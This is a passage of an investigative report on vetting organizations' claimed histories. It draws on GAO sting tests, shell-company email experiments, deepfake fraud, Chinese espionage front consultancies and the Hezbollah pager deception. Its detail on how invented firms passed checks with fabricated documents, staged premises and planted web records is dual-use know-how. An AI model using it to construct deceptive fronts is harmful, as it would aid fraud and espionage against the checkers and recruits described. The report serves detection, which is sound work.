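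Written testimonials are no better evidence than logos until somebody has spoken to the client, and even then the client may be part of the deception. In the New Jersey case, the two men and the other American helpers earned nearly $700,000 between them, and the FBI says that North Korean workers deliberately approach people under financial stress. Referees should be easier to recruit than these helpers, because giving a good reference by phone takes much less effort than keeping a stranger's laptop at home for a year.

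Firms can also vouch for each other. A consultancy may name a logistics company as its client, while the logistics company's website names the consultancy as a trusted partner, so each seems to have independent support. The checker should put the client through the same tests as the consultancy, starting with when the client and its domain first appeared, and then find out whether either firm has dealt with anyone outside the pair.

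Some references from a fabricated organization will be honest. A front can do a small job properly to gain a satisfied client, and AI makes real work cheaper. The client can confirm the job and its date, but not that the organization existed eight years earlier or that its director is who he says he is.

### Records that the client writes

The US government keeps references on its suppliers that the suppliers can't write themselves. When a larger federal contract ends, and normally once a year during a long one, the agency that bought the work records an evaluation in the Contractor Performance Assessment Reporting System (CPARS). Officials rate things such as quality and punctuality and explain their ratings. The contractor may reply and can ask a more senior official to review a disagreement, but the agency decides the final evaluation. Other agencies can read it before they award a contract.

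A database of client evaluations avoids most of the problems with a reference list. Clients write their evaluations near the time of the work, whether or not the contractor would have chosen them as references, so unhappy clients' opinions stay in the database along with those of happy clients.

Private checkers can't search CPARS, because the evaluations are confidential. A contractor can offer its own copy, but the agency needs to confirm it. Anyone can look up federal contracts by company, agency, date and amount on USAspending.gov. A firm that claims to have advised a federal department directly in 2018 should normally appear there, unless the purchase was very small or the work was classified. Subcontractors are listed less reliably, because the main contractor reports them.

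Someone who buys a company can inherit even this kind of record, because agencies may take account of work by the company's predecessors. The evaluations also describe the contractor rather than everyone who works for it. IBTimes UK's *FBI Probe Reveals North Korean IT Contractor Worked for US Federal Agency* reports that in July 2026 the FBI found a North Korean worker at a federal agency it has not named. Experts thought the worker had probably come through a contractor or subcontractor. A contractor with excellent ratings could have supplied that worker in good faith.

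### What a call still proves

A video call used to be a reasonable way to confirm that somebody was real, but criminals have since used AI to defeat this check. CrowdStrike's *How adversaries are using GenAI for social engineering attacks* describes a February 2024 fraud in which criminals cloned executives' faces and voices from recordings and obtained $25.6 million. The 2025 article also says that North Korean applicants may have been using AI to compose their answers during interviews. By July 2026, FBI official Todd Hemmen was saying that the bureau saw AI at every stage from application to employment, including video interviews and convincing deepfakes, according to IBTimes UK.

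An impostor could also imitate a real person's face. *새 직원, 알고 보니 해커*, a Korean-language Voice of America report by 조 from December 2026, describes an FBI warning that North Korean hackers secretly recorded webcam video of about 900 technology workers and used it in thefts of cryptocurrency worth $400 million. Someone with such a recording could try to pass as a real former employee, perhaps claiming that person's real work history too.

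Yet the same operations still pay people. Greig quotes an FBI notice that lists on-camera appearances, interviews, fingerprint submissions and even urine tests among the services that North Korean workers buy from Americans. A urine test requires a person, but it is harder to say why they still pay people to appear on camera. Deepfakes may fail too often, or a willing person may be cheap. Either way, a real person on the screen may be a stand-in who has never worked for the organization.

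Asking the person on a video call to turn sideways or move a hand across their face can expose a bad face swap, but passing these tests proves very little. An AI system can also improvise, so a quick and natural reply to an odd question isn't evidence of a real memory. The call is still useful because the checker can ask for details, such as what the client did with the finished report, who objected to it and which other firms bid for the work, and then put the same questions separately to somebody the organization didn't choose.

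Agreement between the organization's own witnesses deserves less weight than it used to, because they could be AI voices working from the same notes. Such voices can avoid the contradictions that might expose human accomplices, such as different accounts of where the office was.

A checker who calls the referee back doesn't have to judge whether the voice is real. The checker ends the conversation, finds the main number of the referee's employer independently, and asks for the referee by name. Someone who has cloned the referee's face and voice still doesn't control the employer's switchboard. This works however good the imitation is, as long as the number comes from a reliable source, such as a regulator's register, an old invoice or a snapshot of the employer's website from several years ago.

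Calling a referee back through their employer is useful only if the employer is genuine, because a fake employer is part of the same front. Even if the employer is genuine, a callback can't expose a referee who works there but is lying for a friend. In that case, it helps to ask for something the employer holds, such as the purchase order or the name of a colleague who used the work.

### Three references and one client

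Suppose an invented institute, Calder Fenn Research, offers three references to support its claim that it has done policy research since 2014. All three speak warmly on video calls, and their accounts agree. The checker spends an afternoon following them up and meanwhile searches for a client the institute didn't mention.

| Witness | Where the checker got the name | What the follow-up found |
|---|---|---|
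| A former analyst, "2016 to 2019" | The institute | Her university has no record of her, and her LinkedIn account dates from November 2025 |
| The operations director of a freight company | The institute | The company dates from September 2025, and its website names no customer or partner except the institute |
| An economist at a well-known foundation | The institute | Reached through the foundation's switchboard, the real economist has never heard of the institute |
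| The policy officer of a fruit growers' association | The association's printed newsletter | Reached through an old directory, she confirms that she paid for a report in February 2026 |

The policy officer has no complaint about the institute. It delivered a sensible report on water prices, two weeks late. She forwards the original emails and the invoice, and mentions that the director offered her a discount because the association would be one of his first clients.

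Her account fits the other records, which show no sign of a working institute before autumn 2025. The remark about first clients could have been sales talk, and one conversation with a director isn't enough to establish what his colleagues did in 2016. But the director had no reason to think a checker would ever hear the remark. The institute could still counter this evidence by naming a client who paid for work before 2025 and can produce the invoice.

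The institute supplied the link for the call with the economist, and somebody with the economist's name and face appeared on it. It is hard to think of an innocent explanation for this, though there might be one for a missing client from 2016. The checker should tell the real economist, keep a record of the call and stop sending the institute anything confidential.

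## What happened when investigators posed as invented firms

Records and witnesses can expose a fabricated organization only if somebody consults them. Covert tests are a better guide to how often that happens than court cases, which cover only the deceptions that somebody eventually discovered. In a covert test, investigators or researchers pose as an invented customer or firm and record what the checkers do, so they know about the deception even if the checkers miss it.

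The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, has taken invented firms through entire application processes. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman have run much larger tests by email.

### Emails to company-formation firms

The political scientists began with firms that set up companies for customers. International standards require these firms to find out who will really own each company, because criminals can otherwise use it to hide money. They invented 21 international consultants and sent the firms thousands of emails in the consultants' names (Sharman, 2014, *Global Shell Games*). Each consultant wanted to buy a company and asked which identity documents the firm required, if any.

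*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of 7,146 approaches to almost 3,800 firms in 2010 and 2011, and of about 5,400 more approaches a decade later.

| Response | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refused the customer | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Required certified photo identification | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Required photo identification, but not certified | 10.2% | 9.1% |
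| Required no identification | 8.7% | 10% |

About a quarter of the firms that replied in the first round asked for certified photo identification, which the researchers counted as full compliance. Another 22% were willing to form the company without any identification. The researchers didn't test whether firms would have noticed a fake passport, so an impostor could probably have got past more than 22% of them.

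The other firms' silence is harder to interpret. Some may have ignored the emails because they were suspicious, and many American firms probably serve only domestic customers. But suspicious firms should have avoided the riskier customers more often. The researchers had given some consultants profiles that suggested a corrupt official, a money launderer or a terrorist financier, yet Sharman reports that response and compliance rates hardly varied between obviously high-risk and low-risk customers. Firms were, however, warier of possible terrorist financing, and American firms took more care when an email falsely claimed that the US tax authority enforced the ownership rules.

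Firms in tax havens were less likely than those in rich countries to accept a customer without identification. According to Findley and colleagues, a customer would have had to approach more than 25 firms in tax havens, on average, to find one that required no identification, compared with about 10 in the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. American firms rarely answered, but more than 40% of those that did required no identification.

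Countries' official grades for following the international standards didn't predict these differences well. In *Anonymous shell companies*, Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017) analysed 2,161 of the project's requests, sent to firms in 176 countries, and found that the grades explained less than 4% of the variation in what firms did. A checker therefore can't assume that somebody identified a company's owner just because the company comes from a country with good grades.

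The second round showed no improvement, but the researchers warn against reading much into the small decline because they used a new list of firms and the industry had changed. Their percentages for that round add up to slightly more than 100. Between the two rounds, several countries had created registers of companies' real owners without verifying the entries. The British register, for example, listed a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven. Britain has since introduced identity checks, but nobody has published a third round to show whether they made a difference.

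### Twelve real companies and 5,000 banks

Banks have more staff and stricter rules than company-formation firms, and regulators have fined some of them billions of dollars for failing to check their customers. The researchers tested banks next, but without impostors, because lying to a bank in writing can be a crime. Instead, they legally incorporated 12 companies just for the study and had assistants write to banks using the assistants' real names (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021, *Behavioral Institutionalism*).

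The assistants emailed about 5,000 banks three times each, requesting a business account and asking what documents they would need. They also wrote to about 7,000 intermediary firms. Some of the companies came from places that banks are supposed to treat as risky, such as Pakistan and the Seychelles, and others came from Australia and New Zealand. The emails gave figures for recent business ranging from $500,000 to $30 million. Even the largest figure was true in a sense, because the companies' owner, one of the three researchers, had received that much in research grants over several years.

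About 75% of the banks had ignored a harmless inquiry that the researchers sent beforehand, so silence is again weak evidence. *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024), the published version of the study, found that banks distinguished only marginally, if at all, between high-risk and low-risk companies when deciding whether to engage with them, offer an account or properly identify the owner. The amount of money made no difference. The 116 scholars the researchers had asked to predict the results had instead expected banks to be highly sensitive to risk.

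Banks did reply less often and refuse more often when a company showed signs of terrorist financing, according to *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021), a report by ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists. But the banks tended to accept or reject these companies outright rather than look into their backgrounds. About a third of the requests for documents didn't specify that the documents had to identify the real owner, so an employee's passport might have been enough.

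The researchers think the most likely explanation is that staff were following a routine. Banks use manuals and checklists to tell staff how to handle new customers, and many of the replies clearly came from templates. Findley and colleagues quote a similar complaint from the head of the international body that sets standards against money laundering, who said that most banks and companies "make sure forms are filled in correctly" without concentrating on the real risks.

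A first email reply is only part of a bank's due diligence, and a bank that sent a standard list of documents might have looked much harder before opening an account. The study measured replies, offers and requests for identification, so it can't show whether anyone would eventually have asked how a newly formed company had done $30 million of business.

### Licenses for radioactive materials

GAO's investigators pursued their applications until they received a decision. In three investigations, they tested US controls on radioactive materials, which hospitals, builders and researchers use. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses users in some states, and state regulators license them in the rest.

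Kutz, Aloise and Cooney (2007) described the first of these tests to a Senate subcommittee in *Nuclear Security*. Investigators incorporated two companies that existed only on paper, then applied to the NRC for one license and to a state regulator for another. Nine days later, an NRC examiner phoned to point out faults in the application. To correct one of them, the company had to give written assurance that it would return its equipment to its office between jobs. The company had no office, but the investigators faxed the assurance and received the NRC license about four weeks after applying.

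The NRC had given its examiners a list of 12 checks for new applicants, including a web search for the company and a call to the state to confirm its registration. Examiners could skip the checks if they saw no reason for suspicion. The call would not have helped much, because the company really was registered. Kutz and colleagues thought that web searches or calls to local offices would have raised serious doubts, and that a routine visit would have exposed the firm.

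The state examiner called too, but she said she would inspect the office and storage facilities before granting a license. The investigators had neither, so they withdrew their application. Her department had a longstanding policy of visiting every new applicant.

The NRC suspended its licensing program when it learned of the test and issued new guidance within two weeks. "We've fixed the problem," said Edward McGaffigan, an NRC commissioner, in the Los Angeles Times' *Dirty-bomb material bought in GAO sting*. He said new licenses would now require a visit to the company or a meeting at the NRC's offices. But Kutz and colleagues reported that the guidance only helped examiners decide whether a visit or meeting was necessary.

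In a second test, described in GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016), the investigators invented three companies and leased vacant premises for each, but left them unfurnished. By then regulators were supposed to visit unknown applicants. In two cases, officials learned enough from their questions during the visit to refuse the license. In the third, the official accepted the investigators' assurances without examining key parts of the supposed business, and the company got its license.

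Duncan White, a senior health physicist at the NRC, wrote in the agency's reply that the state regulator that granted the license had not completed all the required steps, while the two offices that refused had. The NRC and the states retrained their licensing staff, and White maintained that the existing regulations were adequate. In 2019 the NRC updated its guidance to require in-person visits to all unknown applicants, which GAO accepted as an adequate response to one of its recommendations.

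In the third test, the investigators went directly to sellers instead of regulators. They set up five shell companies with websites but no premises, according to the NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation*. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) reports that two vendors accepted a forged license and sent invoices, which the investigators paid before refusing delivery. For orders of that size, the vendors did not have to ask the regulator whether the license was genuine. A third order failed because somebody recognized the license as fraudulent, though the NRC doesn't explain how.

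The NRC stressed that the public had never been in danger and reminded license holders of the existing rules. It agreed that vendors should have to confirm such licenses with the regulator and proposed a rule to require this, but in March 2024 its commissioners split two to two and the rule failed. As of March 2026, GAO listed the recommendation as still open, with no further action taken. The investigators had found the same weakness in 2007, when a supplier's representative told them his company didn't check customers' licenses with the NRC.

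### An office at the Alamo

GAO also tested a program that gives small firms in poor areas an advantage in winning federal contracts. To qualify, a firm must have its main office in one of these areas, known as HUBZones, and at least 35% of its employees must live in them. The Small Business Administration (SBA) decides which firms qualify.

*Hubzone Program* (Kutz and Causseaux, 2008) reports that the Small Business Administration (SBA) certified all four firms that investigators invented. The firms' main offices were a Starbucks, two rented mailboxes and an office suite that the investigators could use for a few hours a month. The SBA asked only one firm for supporting documents, which the investigators fabricated. It visited none of the addresses, according to CNNMoney's *GAO finds HUBZone program rife with fraud* (2008), and a web search for any of them would have raised doubts.

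The same investigators visited some real firms in the program and found ten around Washington that didn't meet its requirements. One had qualified with a small room above a dentist's office, which contained a computer and a filing cabinet. Visiting also let the investigators speak to a witness the firm had not chosen, the building's owner, who told them that nobody had worked there "for some time".

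The SBA then began asking for much more paperwork. For the retest in GAO's *Small Business Administration* (2010), the investigators invented four more firms, including one with its main office at the Alamo, the historic Texas fort. Over seven months the SBA asked that firm for a lease, a utility bill, birth certificates, payroll records, bank statements and three years of tax returns. The investigators made them all up, and the SBA certified the firm. It also certified a firm based in a rental storage unit, which took 14 months, and one whose address was a city hall. The fourth application failed only because the SBA kept losing the documents until the investigators gave up.

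The request for tax returns is the clearest example in these tests of officials asking about several years of an applicant's past. But the applicant supplied the returns, so their dates were self-declared. GAO began its investigation only in October 2008 and submitted the Alamo application that December. A newly created firm could not have filed three years of returns. The SBA would probably have discovered this if it had looked up the incorporation date itself or obtained the returns directly from the tax authority.

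SBA officials replied that it was unreasonable to expect them to detect firms backed by so many false documents. They added that anyone who submitted a false sworn statement risked prosecution, and that competitors would probably protest if such a firm won a contract. The threat of prosecution may deter real owners from exaggerating, but it does little when the owner is invented. Competitors can help only after the firm has been certified and won a contract. The officials had a stronger argument about resources, since the program had about 9,300 firms and the SBA mainly visited those that had already won large contracts, but a web search for the Alamo's address would have taken only a few seconds.

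### The federal agency that Congress never created

Investigators also tested a US Defense Department program that gives law-enforcement agencies surplus equipment, some of it too sensitive for public sale. GAO's *DOD Excess Property* (2017) describes how they invented a federal law-enforcement agency, built a website about its work and applied by email in late 2016. The Marshall Project's *How Fake Cops Got $1.2 Million in Real Weapons* (2017) adds that the invented agency's address was an empty lot.

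Program staff found mistakes in the application and told the applicants that they would be approved once they had corrected them. The approval came in early 2017. Nobody phoned or visited the agency or its supposed headquarters. A federal agency needs legal authority to exist, and the staff did ask which law had created this one. The investigators replied with an invented section of the US Code, the published collection of federal laws. Apparently nobody looked it up, though the Code is available online.

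The investigators then requested more than 100 items worth about $1.2 million, including night-vision goggles, and got approval in less than a week. Staff at two of the three warehouses where they collected the equipment did not check their identification. Staff at one warehouse gave them slightly more than the approved quantity.

The Defense Logistics Agency, which runs the program, did not dispute the findings. Its officials visited 13 participating federal agencies in April 2017, soon after they learned of the test. The Department of Defense accepted all four of GAO's recommendations.

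### Which checks caught the impostors

| GAO test | Evidence of the past | Site visit | Confirmation with an outside authority | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC license, 2007 | None reported | No | None reported | Licensed |
| State license, 2007 | None reported | Announced | None reported | Withdrawn by investigators |
| Three licenses, 2016 | None reported | Thorough in two cases | None reported | Two refused, one granted |
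| Three orders from vendors, 2022 | None reported | None reported | Not required | Two accepted, one stopped |
| Four HUBZone firms, 2008 | None reported | No | None reported | All certified |
| Four HUBZone firms, 2010 | Tax returns supplied by applicants | No | None reported | Three certified, one abandoned |
| Surplus equipment, 2017 | None reported | No | No | Approved |

Excluding orders from vendors, the investigators made 14 applications, and ten succeeded. Of the four that failed, two failed because of a thorough site visit, one because of the prospect of a visit, and one because an office lost the paperwork. These figures can't be used to estimate how often impostors succeed in general, because there were very few applications and the investigators usually went where GAO already had reason to suspect weak controls.

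Site visits have the best record, but they were tested on invented firms that were easy to catch. In the 2016 test, the investigators left their premises empty. A faker with more money could rent a furnished office and staff it for the day. How thoroughly officials question the applicant also matters. Officials who asked about the staff and the planned work refused the license, while one who accepted assurances granted it.

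Checking with an outside authority could have exposed the forged license in 2022 and the invented law in 2017, probably with one phone call or search. But the authority may have been deceived too. In 2007 and 2016 regulators had issued the investigators real licenses, so a seller who asked only whether the license was genuine would have been told yes. The investigators altered their copies in both tests, so the seller would also have had to compare the details. Confirming a license also doesn't show how carefully the regulator examined the firm.

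In several of these tests, NRC, SBA and Defense Department staff all wrote or telephoned with corrections and further questions, sometimes for months. But they were mostly checking that the application was complete, and an impostor can submit a complete application too.

The tests show much less about whether checking an organization's history would have exposed it as fake. Most of the invented firms were only a few months old and didn't need to claim to be older. Finding no trace of them in a web search would have been a reason for caution, but a genuine new building contractor might have left no trace either. A minimum-age rule would have excluded genuine new firms along with the invented ones. Only the HUBZone firms with three years of tax returns clearly claimed a past that the investigators had to invent. GAO's accounts don't mention any official who looked up the age of a website, checked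 an archive or called a former client.

All of these tests also took place before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The investigators passed the checks with emails, simple websites and documents made with ordinary office software, so AI would have saved some work but was not necessary. Some buyers check more carefully, as Hezbollah's did before it bought the booby-trapped pagers of 2024. A more demanding test today would give an invented firm several years of AI-written reports, staff profiles and client correspondence, then ask checkers to examine its past.

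## Real fronts and what exposed them

GAO's invented firms had to pass one set of checks, and GAO then published the results. The people behind real fronts usually need them for longer, for example to keep obtaining inside information, and outsiders learn about the fronts only if something goes wrong. The table compares five cases, ordered from the least elaborate fake history to the most. The first four are suspected espionage fronts that posed as consultancies and similar bodies. The fifth is the supposed business behind the exploding pagers sold to Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group and political party.

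| Front | Past that a checker could have found | Target | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four consultancy websites, 2026 | Domains at most four months old | Western security analysts | An analyst's public question |
| RiverMerge and three other firms | Domains from 2024 and two Colorado companies | Americans with government experience | A researcher looking through job advertisements |
| 13 websites seized in June 2026 | Two and a half years at most | Americans with security clearances | Targets who reported odd dealings |
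| Foresight and related firms | Domains from late 2021 and early 2022 | Policy researchers and former officials | Researchers investigating RiverMerge |
| The pager business | A license from a real brand, and web pages from 2023 | Hezbollah | The explosions |

As far as public accounts show, nobody exposed any of the five by comparing its claimed history with independent dates. That comparison works well on some commercial scams. Security Boulevard's *Major Scam Network Triad Nexus Adapts Operations to Avoid U.S. Scrutiny* (2026) describes Bole CDN, a front that claimed to have served 10,000 clients since 2015, although the company was registered in March 2025. The suspected espionage fronts gave checkers less to compare. Published accounts describe their untraceable staff and clients but give hardly any founding dates.

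### RiverMerge and the roofing company's website

Researchers at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) found RiverMerge Strategies by searching LinkedIn for jobs advising on geopolitical risk. RiverMerge's domain dated from 7 May 2024 and its Colorado company from 3 June. By January 2025 RiverMerge was advertising for people with government experience and for recruiters with good contacts in Washington, according to an FDD memo (May 2025).

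Anyone who checked only the Colorado register would have found a real company at the address RiverMerge gave. But the domain's registration data pointed to Beijing, and the website listed a phone number with a Chinese prefix. The clients were also invented, with names and logos that matched sample designs graphic artists had posted on Pinterest and Dribbble. An image search for one logo might have revealed this.

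Passive DNS led FDD from RiverMerge to four other websites. Between December 2024 and March 2025, one server hosted all five and apparently nothing else. One of the four belonged to Smiao Intelligence, a real Chinese internet-services company. The others were Dustrategy, supposedly a headhunting firm; Tsubasa Insight, supposedly a Japanese policy consultancy; and Wavemax Innov, supposedly a research institute in Singapore. Unrelated businesses often rent space on the same server, but a server reserved for a handful of sites normally has one operator. The four other sites also shared a security certificate, which RiverMerge's did not use. When FDD's researchers opened the secure version of Wavemax's site, they got an error message that named Dustrategy.

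Whoever built the sites copied parts of real ones. About 90% of the code in Dustrategy's home page matched that of Kforce, a real staffing company. Tsubasa Insight's code still contained the name of the Japanese life-sciences consultancy it came from. Wavemax described itself as a public policy nonprofit, but its site was partly copied from a New Jersey roofing company's, and its "About Us" section still mentioned "Damage Roofing Repair". On 6 February 2025, a Craigslist advertisement in Washington invited recently laid-off government employees to apply to Wavemax.

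Smiao was the only one of the five with a long record. Its domain dated from 2017 and its parent company apparently from 2012. The other firms didn't use that record, presumably because it would have linked them to China. RiverMerge and Tsubasa Insight even stopped using a little-known Chinese email provider in June and September 2024, but stored DNS records still show they had used it. Smiao's site went offline in March 2025 while Reuters was reviewing FDD's findings, but FDD had saved a copy in February.

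The evidence that one operator controlled the sites is stronger than the evidence of espionage. Smiao's services included web development, so it could have built the sites for a customer without knowing what they were for. FDD thinks people at Smiao probably created the network for intelligence work, largely because the firms resembled earlier Chinese operations and sought the same kind of recruit. It also ran RiverMerge's articles through an AI-detection tool, which rated them very likely machine-written. That rating adds little evidence, because honest consultancies also use AI and such tools make mistakes, as they apparently did with the invented freelancer's article for Wired.

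### Thirteen websites and seven recruits

Researchers found RiverMerge without any known complaint from a target, but complaints from targets exposed the 13 websites that US authorities seized on 10 June 2026. According to the Justice Department, the operators began creating the sites in November 2023 and advertised jobs such as "Senior Analyst" on Upwork, Wellfound and other hiring platforms. *FBI seizes over a dozen websites it says were used by Chinese* (Lybrand, 2026) reports that the FBI's affidavit lists seven people recruited through the sites. The recruiters asked for papers on subjects such as US-China relations and pressed for inside information. It is unclear whether anyone handed over classified material.

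Investigators identified the sites from information that targets volunteered, according to AP's *FBI seizes 13 websites that officials say were used by China* (2026). Dan Wierzbicki, who heads counterintelligence and cyber work at the FBI's Washington field office, said some targets had found it strange that a consultancy paid them in cryptocurrency or through an unusual online service. They had evidently accepted work, and in some cases money, before they reported their suspicions.

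Some of the sites would have failed a short check at the start:

- One contained the names of characters from the comedy film *Anchorman*. They were staff according to FDD's *FBI Web Domain Seizures Highlight China’s Virtual Espionage Strategy* (2026), but Lybrand says they had supplied testimonials.
- One called itself Global Peace Foundation – Indonesia. The real foundation states in Global Peace Foundation's *Notice on Fraudulent Recruitment Messages from Website and Social Media Accounts* that it had no connection with the site, and it could presumably have told an applicant the same.
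- Others reused text and photographs from real companies overseas, which a search for a distinctive sentence might have revealed.

Nobody has published what checks, if any, the seven recruits made before they accepted. The operators tried to look professional, using contracts and confidentiality agreements. The confidentiality agreements may also have discouraged recruits from asking others about the firm.

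The people behind the sites denied that any foreign government was involved. The FBI believes they acted "wittingly or unwittingly" for the Chinese government, while the Chinese embassy called the allegations fabricated. According to The Washington Times (2026), the affidavit places the websites in Arizona, New York, Germany and Britain. These may be the hosting locations, since Lybrand reports that the people allegedly running the scheme were all overseas.

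A week before the seizures, on 3 June, security and intelligence agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States had issued a joint warning about Chinese military intelligence, as MI5's *Five Eyes Joint Bulletin* (2026) records. These countries form the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Five Eyes' *Safeguarding Our Secrets*, the bulletin itself, describes how the recruitment usually goes:

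1. The recruiter advertises a job and ranks the résumés by how likely each applicant is to have access to sensitive information.
2. If there is an interview, it takes place online. The recruiter may ask about government contacts or, for military applicants, about their unit and base.
3. The applicant writes a trial report on a subject such as international trade or China's relations with another country.
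4. The recruiter says that the client needs more privileged information for further reports, and typically moves the conversation to an encrypted app.
5. The recruit receives between a few hundred and several thousand dollars per report, often from the account of somebody they have never met.

An applicant learns something about a firm at each step of recruitment, even without looking into its past. After ICIJ, the network of investigative journalists, published an investigation of China's repression abroad, a man calling himself William Harrison, from a supposed risk consultancy in Singapore, offered one of its reporters $300 per article. When he moved the conversation to WhatsApp, his contact details showed a Hong Kong number and a different, Chinese name, according to ICIJ's *Chinese spies are posing as recruiters to target officials and journalists*. A second firm, supposedly in New York,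 sent a link that resembled ones state-backed hackers had used before.

### Four websites from the spring of 2026

Such approaches continued after the seizures. On 30 June 2026, the China specialist Bill Hayton asked on X whether a Singapore advisory firm that was contacting Western security analysts was a front for Chinese intelligence. FDD examined the firm's website and found two more that were almost identical and had nearly the same technical setup. None of the three mentioned the others.

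A fourth site shared some of the technical features and was the most careless. This was the site with an unrelated London charity's number and publications dated in the future. Its London and Washington phone numbers came from ranges that regulators reserve for film and television. Its staff page repeated one person's job title in Chinese, apparently by mistake. A checker could have looked up the charity number and the phone numbers in a few minutes without knowing anything about China or geopolitics.

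The domains dated from March, May and June 2026, and all four sites were built with Lovable, an AI website builder. FDD notes that the sites resemble earlier fronts but says the available evidence does not concretely tie them to Chinese intelligence. A dishonest marketing firm or an ordinary scammer could set up a similar site. The evidence that the fourth organization misrepresented itself is much stronger, because the charity number belonged to somebody else no matter who ran the site.

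FDD published its findings ten days after Hayton's question. Hayton knew the field well enough to be suspicious, and his audience included people who could investigate. An analyst who deleted the same message without telling anyone would have protected only herself.

### Whether age helped the Foresight firms

The best public test of whether older fronts are harder to catch is a group of five firms that FDD (2025) described in September 2025. Four of their domains dated from between 16 November 2021 and 8 February 2022, and the fifth was handling email by May 2022. FDD came across the firms while investigating RiverMerge's network. Three of them, including Foresight and Strategy, shared an email server that nobody else used.

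Foresight's domain was more than three years old by the summer of 2025, which would have reassured a checker. But Foresight claimed to be in Taiwan, and FDD found no such company in Asian business directories, in English or Chinese. Two of the other names did appear in an international company database, but FDD concluded that the entries probably belonged to unrelated businesses. A matching name in a register therefore isn't enough without a matching address or officer.

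The operators had years to improve the websites but didn't. Foresight's site included a "John Doe". FDD describes him as the firm's chief executive, while Government Executive describes him as a satisfied client from an unnamed company. Another firm had a partner called James Doe, and its partners' portraits came from a commercial website template, with file names beginning "law-firm". Most of the emails reporters sent to addresses on the sites bounced.

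It isn't known whether the firms recruited anyone before FDD exposed them. FDD argues that the operation probably produced some return because it lasted so long. But keeping a few websites online costs very little, and somebody might have done so for years without success. There is also no group of similar but younger firms to compare them with. The 13 seized websites were newer and still attracted at least seven recruits, which suggests that a front doesn't need an old domain. According to Government Executive, FDD researcher Max Lesser told the news site Nextgov/FCW that such networks "only really need the thinnest veil of cover" for a first approach, and that many don't bother to register a company.

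The fronts' age also gave FDD more evidence. Two of the five websites had gone offline without any apparent public archives, but FDD could still connect them to the others, partly because their job advertisements from 2022 used almost the same wording as Foresight's current ones. An old email record showed that one supposedly Taiwanese firm had used a provider in mainland China. A front opened the previous month would not have left either trace.

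Foresight kept operating after FDD and the press had named both the firm and its contact person, "Keven Lee". Late in 2025, someone using that name approached a former senior State Department official. Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese spies targeted former State official for Venezuela research* (2026) reports that the official had a video interview, after which a supposed executive asked for 1,000 words on US policy toward Venezuela that drew on conversations with State Department colleagues. The official became suspicious at that point. A search for the firm's name before the interview would probably have brought up the earlier reports.

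Staff at the firm Nimbus Hub also allegedly kept seeking information after the firm was exposed. FDD had identified its website in November 2025 as part of a network of more than 100 suspicious domains, and OpenAI linked it in February 2026 to people running operations tied to Chinese intelligence. FDD's *Chinese Virtual Espionage Operation Targeted Congressional Staffer* (2026) describes how a Nimbus Hub staff member offered $10,000 to an employee of the US House committee that investigates the Chinese Communist Party. The employee told his supervisors, and the committee let him keep talking to learn about the recruiters' methods.

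Searching for a firm's name together with words such as "fake" or "front" takes a minute and is worth doing, because some operators keep a name after it has been exposed. A clean result means much less, because operators can also replace exposed sites quickly. After the US government disrupted a Russian network of imitation news sites in 2024, its operators had replacements online within a day.

### A history for a pager

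The suspected consultancies approached many people and could succeed even if most of them dropped out, but the pager operation had to convince a single buyer, Hezbollah, which had good reason to be careful. Reuters' *How Hezbollah was fooled into purchasing explosive pagers* (2024) reconstructs how the product was given a false history. Neither the pager, the AR-924, nor its battery existed on the open market, so a buyer who looked them up would otherwise have found nothing.

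The AR-924 pager therefore carried the name of a real Taiwanese brand, Gold Apollo. The company's chairman, Hsu Ching-kuang, said after the attack that a former employee, Teresa Wu, and her "big boss, called Tom" had approached him about a license. He allowed them to design their own products and sell them under his brand. The AR-924 didn't impress him, but he put photographs and a description of it on his company's website.

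| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| About 2021 | Wu and Tom approach Gold Apollo about a license | The chairman's account |
| April 2023 | A forum user called Mikevog writes "I know this product" about the battery | Online records |
| September 2023 | Pages about the pager and battery appear on the website of Apollo Systems HK | Internet records and metadata |
| Late 2023 | Two online battery shops list the battery | Online records |
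| 2024 | Wu registers a company called Apollo Systems in Taipei | Incorporation records |
| February 2024 | Hezbollah receives the pagers and scans them for explosives | Two people familiar with the matter |
| 17 September 2024 | Thousands of pagers explode | Witnesses and public reports |

The pager explosions, and a second attack with walkie-talkies the next day, killed 39 people and wounded more than 3,400. Two Western security sources told Reuters that Mossad, the Israeli intelligence agency, had led the operation. When Reuters published its account, Israel had neither confirmed nor denied a role.

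Reuters established the dates of the web material. It also searched the Hong Kong records for Apollo Systems HK, a search a buyer could have run, and found no such company at the address on the website or anywhere else in the records.

The purpose of the web pages is an inference, though a reasonable one. A former Israeli intelligence officer and two Western security officers thought the websites, shops and forum posts looked like a deception effort. The Israeli, who had no part in the operation, said Hezbollah has serious procedures for checking what it buys. "Not finding anything is not good," he explained. Reuters doesn't report that anybody at Hezbollah read the pages. It does report that Hezbollah checked the pagers by putting them through airport security scanners, which raised no alarm.

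It is unclear how much the invented history contributed to the sale. One person familiar with Hezbollah's internal investigation said the seller kept lowering an already cheap offer until the procurement manager agreed. A famous brand and a very low price might have been enough without the forum posts. Reuters also could not establish who Tom and Mikevog were, where the pagers were made, or whether Wu knew about the plan.

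Calling Gold Apollo on an independently found phone number, as buyers are usually advised to do, would not have worked well here, because the license was real and the company would have confirmed it. Hsu says he was a victim and knew nothing of the plot. A buyer would have had to ask him harder questions, such as who designed the pager and which other customers had received it. By his own account he knew very little about Tom, so he was a poor source on the past of the people making his product.

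The dates were another clue. Mikevog praised the battery's "great datasheet" in April 2023, and Reuters dated the product pages to September, five months later. The datasheet might have circulated privately before then, but a buyer who noticed the gap could have asked where Mikevog had seen a battery that no shop yet appeared to sell.

Getting the license and delivering the pagers took roughly two and a half years. The web material appeared within about nine months, all of it before the pagers arrived. No buyer, brand owner or reporter is known to have exposed the deception before the devices exploded.

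### The fronts that nobody reports
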